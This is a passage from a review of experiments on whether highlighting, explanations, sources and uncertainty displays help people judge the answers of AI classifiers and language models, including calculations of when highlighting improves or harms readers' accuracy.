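Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because the tweets were the easiest to check and the marks on them saved hardly any work. On a crowded circuit board, by contrast, a worker with ten seconds may never look at the faulty part unless it is marked. Heatmaps may have helped because they shortened a long search and led experts to a spot they could judge. But the professionals also knew their tasks better than the volunteers in the other studies did, and no experiment here varied only the ease of checking.

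### What the larger reviews found

The most direct recent summary is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 33 studies of classification tasks, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People who had an AI's answers with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people who had the AI's answers alone by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). With a difference of that size, the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people who have the answers alone.

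The gain from feature attribution over showing only the AI's answers was 0.11. Explanations by similar examples and by counterfactuals had no significant effect. However, the differences between the three types were not significant, so these results don't show that feature attribution is the best method.

Even the small average gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.05, not significantly different from zero, in the studies with the lowest risk of bias and 0.28 in those with the highest. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The meta-analysis also covers only accuracy, so it can't show whether explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

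Newer experiments that count right and wrong advice separately show a similar pattern, though their explanations were not simple highlights. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning accepting right advice and overruling wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the improvement came from accepting more right advice.

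People can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while they became more confident. The study appears to have had only about 27 participants, based on its published statistics. They also saw the explanation after responding to the AI's answer, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds.

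People may need practice to use explanations well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies, comparing people working with an AI against either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people had explanations but were never told the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had explanations and were told the right answer after each case, it did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

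Feedback could teach people what marks tend to look like when the AI is wrong. But none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, and only 24 of the results came from people who had both explanations and feedback. Studies that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways from those that didn't. Zhang and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, and their bars still had no visible benefit, but nine people are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

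In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a virtual machine to cook a perfect soft-boiled egg, with up to five tries per egg. Explanations of which settings to change increased success and reduced the number of tries. A coloured bar chart, a list of rules and a written text worked about equally well, so colour had no apparent advantage. These explanations came close to instructions, and people could see at once whether following them had worked, which they can't do with an explanation of an X-ray result.

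### Does highlighting help when it makes a mistake visible?

A defender of highlighting could reply that these averages mix marks that expose a mistake with marks that hide it. For example, people can see the fracture program's mistake when it marks an old, healed break, but not when it marks a plausible shadow.

This reply requires the highlights to look sensible much less often when the classifier is wrong than when it is right. Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier is right 80% of the time, and its highlights look sensible on 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Sensible highlights then raise the chance that an answer is right only from 80% to 82%. Odd highlights lower it to 67%, so a user who is right 60% of the time alone should still accept the answer. If the highlights looked sensible on only 20% of the wrong answers, sensible ones would raise the chance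 to 95% and odd ones would lower it to 33%.

In the income task, the explanations probably didn't expose the AI's mistakes. Marital status was a sensible reason for predicting a high income, and it appeared prominently whether the AI's confidence was high or barely above chance. The random marks on the tweets looked odd, but they were just as random on right answers as on wrong ones, so they could only make people more suspicious in general. Colouring the evidence for both sides of a beer review comes closer to exposing mistakes, since it shows the reader the evidence against the classifier's prediction. It did reduce overreliance, which supports the view that exposing mistakes helps, but the reader still had to decide which side was stronger.

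People may also respond differently to the same explanation. Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations of individual predictions improved accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and unsure, the explanations reduced overreliance among people with a low *need for cognition*, who don't particularly enjoy hard thinking, but increased it among people with a high one. We might expect the reverse from the lessons with ready-made highlights, which were more useful to students who resisted their first answers. People who enjoy hard thinking may be better at inventing reasons why a wrong explanation makes sense.

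The heatmap experiments fit the reply best, but heatmaps expose some mistakes better than others. The published rates imply that the X-ray program missed two of the seven images with lesions and raised false alarms on three of the 43 without. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on images with and without lesions, was 82.2%. A radiologist who looked at the marked spots, rejected the three false alarms and accepted everything else would reach 85.7%, while one who accepted the false alarms but found the two missed lesions would reach 96.5%.

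A heatmap is well suited to catching false alarms, because the radiologist can look at the marked spot and find healthy tissue. It helps much less with catching a missed lesion if the lesion has no mark, and a mark elsewhere could draw attention away from it. To test the defender's reply directly, researchers would need to sort a classifier's mistakes in advance by whether the marks expose them, then compare how often people overrule each kind with and without the marks.

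## Experiments with highlighted language-model answers

Highlighting the sentences that mattered in a language model's reasoning could help readers, who seem to have trouble identifying them on their own. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can pick out a step in a model's reasoning that influenced a later step. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

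### How well readers judge a model's reasoning

To establish the correct answers, Levy and colleagues had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, write out their reasoning on 15 school maths problems. They then took a target sentence from the reasoning, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always chose the most probable next word, so only the deletion could change the result. A second language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less meant the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a rating of 8 or more meant it hadn't. The researchers checked a sample of 200 by hand and found no errors.

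Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions about which earlier sentence had influenced a target sentence. Each question marked four candidates, only one of which had influenced the target. Participants also saw how the target sentence would have begun without the influential one. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%, and people who took longer did no better. Participants were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

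Agreement among participants wasn't a reliable guide either. At least half of them chose the same sentence on 25 of the questions, and the most popular choice was right on 10 of those (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, which isn't a possible share of 25 questions. With so few questions, the 95% interval is wide, from about 23% to 59%.

One example suggests why the task was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead began to write what it should find first. An earlier sentence that repeats the distances is a more obvious choice, but the model could still find them in the problem without it.

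Bolding that sentence would highlight a real influence on the model's writing, but it wouldn't help anyone check that James runs 540 metres. The sentence with the distances would be more useful for checking, although deleting it made no difference to the target. Levy and colleagues measured influence on a later sentence, whereas Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to measure influence on the final answer. A sentence can change what a model writes next without changing its answer, especially on problems this easy.

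Readers also disagree about which steps matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and asked which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

But people may be able to notice a mistake without knowing which step was influential. Lim and colleagues planted one error in some of the texts. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, participants located the error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported one in 7.7% of the correct texts. They did worse with a format that stated a plan before carrying it out, locating 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reporting one in 19.2% of the correct texts. Even so, more people preferred this format overall than any other.

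These percentages come from small numbers. The false-alarm rates correspond to about two and five mistakes in 26 texts each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The texts were short, averaging about four steps, so there was little to search. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people checked reasoning faster and more accurately when they could interact with it than when they read it as plain text. Layout can therefore help, but neither study tested highlighting on its own.

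### Highlighting the facts that an answer uses

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested highlighting on its own. In their technique, Highlighted Chain of Thought, a model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts, then writes its reasoning with the same tags around the phrases that use those facts. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can match a highlighted phrase in the reasoning to the fact it uses in the question.

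The highlights show supporting facts, which may not be what caused the model's answer. The researchers tagged 15 examples by hand for the models to imitate, treating a phrase as a key fact if nobody could answer the question without it. This rule is based on what the question requires, not on what influences the model. The model chooses the tags in its own answers, and the technique doesn't delete a tagged fact to see whether the answer changes.

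Nguyen and colleagues collected 120 highlighted responses, half right and half wrong, to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions. They then removed the highlighting tags to make plain versions with the same wording. They randomly assigned 63 students to see either highlighted or plain responses. Each student judged whether ten responses were right, with up to two minutes for each.

| Version | Average time (seconds) | Correct judgments when the model was right | Correct judgments when the model was wrong |
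|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 47.26 | 84.48% ± 20.28 | 54.83% ± 30.13 |
| Plain | 62.38 | 78.82% ± 28.26 | 72.21% ± 21.99 |

Students who saw highlights took 24% less time than students who saw plain text. Their acceptance rate for right answers was 5.66 percentage points higher, but they also accepted 45.17% of the wrong answers, compared with 27.79% for the plain-text group. They were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a *d′* of about 1.14 compared with 1.39.

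The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. If the ± figures are standard deviations between students and the two groups were about the same size, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −7 to +18 points on right answers and from about −31 to −4 points on wrong answers. The loss on wrong answers is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The way the researchers handled the time limit may have exaggerated the benefit. If a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded that the student had judged the model wrong. This counted against the student when the model was right and in the student's favour when it was wrong. Students with plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often.

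Suppose students ran out of time on 10% of judgments with plain text and 3% with highlights, whether the model was right or wrong. Among the judgments they completed, accuracy on right answers would be 87.6% with plain text and 87.1% with highlights, so the benefit of highlighting would disappear. Accuracy on wrong answers would be 69.1% with plain text and 53.4% with highlights, so most of the harm would remain.

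Some of the wrong answers that students accepted suggest how the highlights misled them. One question asked how many field goals a player kicked in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned three, but the model did not highlight the last one and answered two. The highlights may have accurately shown what the model used, but they drew attention away from the third field goal, which would have revealed the mistake.

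In another case, the model highlighted the right facts but left out a step. Arash has 90 yen, a festival costs 420 yen, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model calculated the club's share, 84 yen, but did not subtract it, so it gave the amount Arash still needed as 330 yen instead of 246. A student who only checked that the highlighted numbers matched the question would have found nothing wrong. In a third case, the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlighting the inputs doesn't help readers catch that kind of mistake unless they also do the multiplication.

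Highlights saved students time, perhaps because they helped students find the facts sooner, or perhaps because they made students feel satisfied before they had checked the reasoning. Only the second would make students accept more wrong answers.

### When faster and more accurate still means worse calibrated

Half of the responses in the experiment were wrong, but many models do much better than that on ordinary questions. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the model gets right. The effect of highlighting on the reader's overall accuracy is

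$$\text{net change} = p\times(\text{change when the model is right}) + (1-p)\times(\text{change when the model is wrong}).$$

With the figures from the experiment, this is

$$5.66p - 17.38(1-p).$$

It equals zero when

$$p = \frac{17.38}{5.66+17.38}\approx 75.4\%.$$

By this estimate, highlighting makes readers' judgments more accurate overall if the model is right more than about three-quarters of the time. The table shows what to expect from 100 answers:

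| Answers the model gets right | Correct judgments, plain | Correct judgments, highlighted | Wrong answers accepted, plain | Wrong answers accepted, highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.5 | 69.7 | 13.9 | 22.6 |
| 75 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| 90 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 95 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

With a model that is right 90% of the time, highlighting would add 3.4 correct judgments per 100. But readers would also accept more wrong answers, so mistakes would make up 5.6% of the answers they accept instead of 3.8%. Overall accuracy would improve because readers would accept more answers of both kinds, and most answers are right. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be correct 90% of the time, more often than readers with or without highlighting, but their trust wouldn't depend on the answer.

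The highlights raised acceptance of wrong answers about three times as much as acceptance of right ones, so the model had to be right more than 75.4% of the time for them to help overall. This is worse than raising acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, which would help overall with any model that is right more than half the time.

The break-even point also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the model has to be right about 94% of the time before highlighting does more good than harm. A student doing homework might accept that trade-off, but a nurse checking a dose probably wouldn't.

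These thresholds are imprecise. The experiment can't rule out that highlighting didn't help at all with right answers, in which case no model would be accurate enough. If the benefit was at the top of its interval and the harm at the bottom, the break-even point would be below 20%. Readers may also behave differently with a model that is usually right, since they would have less reason to look for mistakes.

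Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlighted answers would raise readers' accuracy by an average of 3.33 points across 17 sets of questions. Part of that gain comes from better answers. Asking a model to tag facts tended to make it more accurate, and the calculation uses this higher accuracy for the highlighted version. On one set of algebra problems, tagging raised a model's accuracy from 81.4% to 96.1%, and readers' estimated accuracy rose by 5.8 points. If the model's accuracy had stayed at 81.4%, the estimated rise for readers would have been only 1.4 points.

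A developer could have the model tag the facts and then hide the tags from the reader. This would keep any improvement that tagging makes to the answers, while removing the highlights that made wrong answers more convincing.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of including supporting details or links to sources in a model's answers. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT and noticed that participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an answer contradicted itself. In the experiment that followed, 308 people each answered eight hard two-choice questions with help from an imaginary AI system called Theta.

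Theta was right on half the questions. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither, and every participant saw all four versions. The explanations gave reasons for believing the answer and didn't necessarily describe how the model had reached it, although many people in the first study assumed they did.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
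|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

With neither, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot study, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

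Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but this difference could be due to chance. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. By these figures, sources help however accurate the model is, so they have no break-even point.

Adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 when Theta was wrong, so it would improve overall accuracy only with a model that is right more than about 57% of the time. With a good model, a designer might include both to improve overall accuracy, but would show only the sources if catching mistakes mattered more.

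Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% for people without sources. People decided for themselves whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links that language models provide.

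Sources also made participants more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong. Their average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 when Theta gave neither an explanation nor sources, and 5.43 when it gave sources alone, although less than a third of their answers with sources alone were right.

Kim and colleagues suggest making sources more noticeable by highlighting them or putting them above the explanation. Their experiment compared answers with and without sources, so it can't show whether highlighting would get more people to click on the sources.

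They also suggest highlighting contradictions. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted the answers they accompanied. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent ones (p = 0.002).

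The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference. Still, people accepted seven in ten of the answers whose own supporting details disproved them. Highlighting the two population figures would make them easier to compare and might lead more readers to do the division. It would also expose a mistake, which the highlights on supporting facts often failed to do.

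### Highlighting what a model is unsure about

Another option is to highlight the words where the model's uncertainty is highest. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and a model's answers to them. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 48, who all saw the same answers.

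One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw uncertain words highlighted in red, with darker red for greater uncertainty. Each word's uncertainty score was one minus the probability the model had given it. A third group saw a single bar for the whole answer. The fourth saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

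| Display | Accepted the model's answer | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Uncertain words in red | 73.0% | 64.8% |
| One bar for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Diagram of the arguments | 66.9% | 64.6% |

Red highlighting made people significantly more likely to agree with the model, although it was meant to show them where to be careful. Estimated acceptance of right answers rose from 82.7% without highlighting to 88.6% with it, and acceptance of wrong answers rose from 51.7% to 57.3%. These similar increases seem to reflect a general rise in agreement. However, a separate table in the paper shows a larger rise for wrong answers, from 47.2% to 58.3%. None of the displays significantly changed how often people were right.

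One possible reason is that a word's probability doesn't reliably indicate whether a claim is true. A model may split its probability between "usually" and "often", a choice that makes no difference to a patient, while assigning high probability to a false statement about a drug. The red background would then mark the harmless words and make the false statement look safe by comparison.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty passage by passage, warns that readers who see highlights on part of an answer may assume that somebody has checked the rest. Some methods estimate uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times and comparing its answers. If the model makes the same false claim every time, these methods give that claim a low uncertainty score.

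People who saw the diagram, by contrast, were no more likely to agree with the model, but they checked less. By the study's estimates, they had a 32% chance of clicking a link on a given question and a 25% chance of searching the web, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere, though if it did, it didn't help them judge it any better.

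We can't attribute these differences only to how finely each display divided up the uncertainty, because the displays also looked different and used scores calculated in different ways. The red words used the model's probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used scores the model generated when prompted to rate its confidence. The comparison between red words and no uncertainty display is cleaner, but it doesn't test highlighting alone because the colour also gave readers new information.

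Warnings can also make people too cautious. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of methods for discouraging overreliance on a language model's advice. The methods reduced overreliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance. Kim and colleagues note that in earlier studies, only some ways of showing uncertainty helped people rely on a model appropriately.

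### Choosing what to highlight

Two readers who see the same yellow background may assume different things about it. Each kind of highlight answers a different question about the text:

| What the highlight marks | What it can tell the reader | What the reader may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the question | Which facts the answer refers to | That no fact is missing and the reasoning is sound |
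| Uncertain words | Where the model might have written something else | That the other words are true |
| A source | Where to check a claim | That the source supports the claim |
| A contradiction | That at least one statement is wrong | That an answer without contradictions is right |
| A step that changed the answer | What influenced the model | That the step is correct |

A designer can reduce this confusion by saying what the colour means. "The model used these facts" is a weaker claim than "key facts", and a note that nobody has checked the answer might discourage readers from treating the colour as approval. Whether readers would heed such a note also needs testing.

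Only the last kind of highlight marks a measured cause, and none of these experiments tested it. Levy and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of highlight would give readers information they couldn't work out for themselves. In the binary-number problem that Bogdan and colleagues analysed, it would mark the sentence where the model began converting the number to decimal, and a reader could then focus on checking the conversion.

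Highlighting the influential step would be most useful when that step contains the mistake. If a model misreads a number early on and everything else follows from it, highlighting the misreading shows the reader where the error is. But if the influential step is a sensible plan and the model makes an arithmetic mistake carrying it out, the highlight could make the answer look better than it is.

Researchers could test this with Nguyen and colleagues' method. One group would see highlights on the steps that changed the model's answer, a second would see no highlights, and a third would see the same number of random steps highlighted. The researchers would again need to sort the wrong answers by whether the highlight exposes the mistake, and should count running out of time separately from judgments. If students varied as much as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, a comparison between two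 groups would need about 106 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in how often they caught wrong answers.
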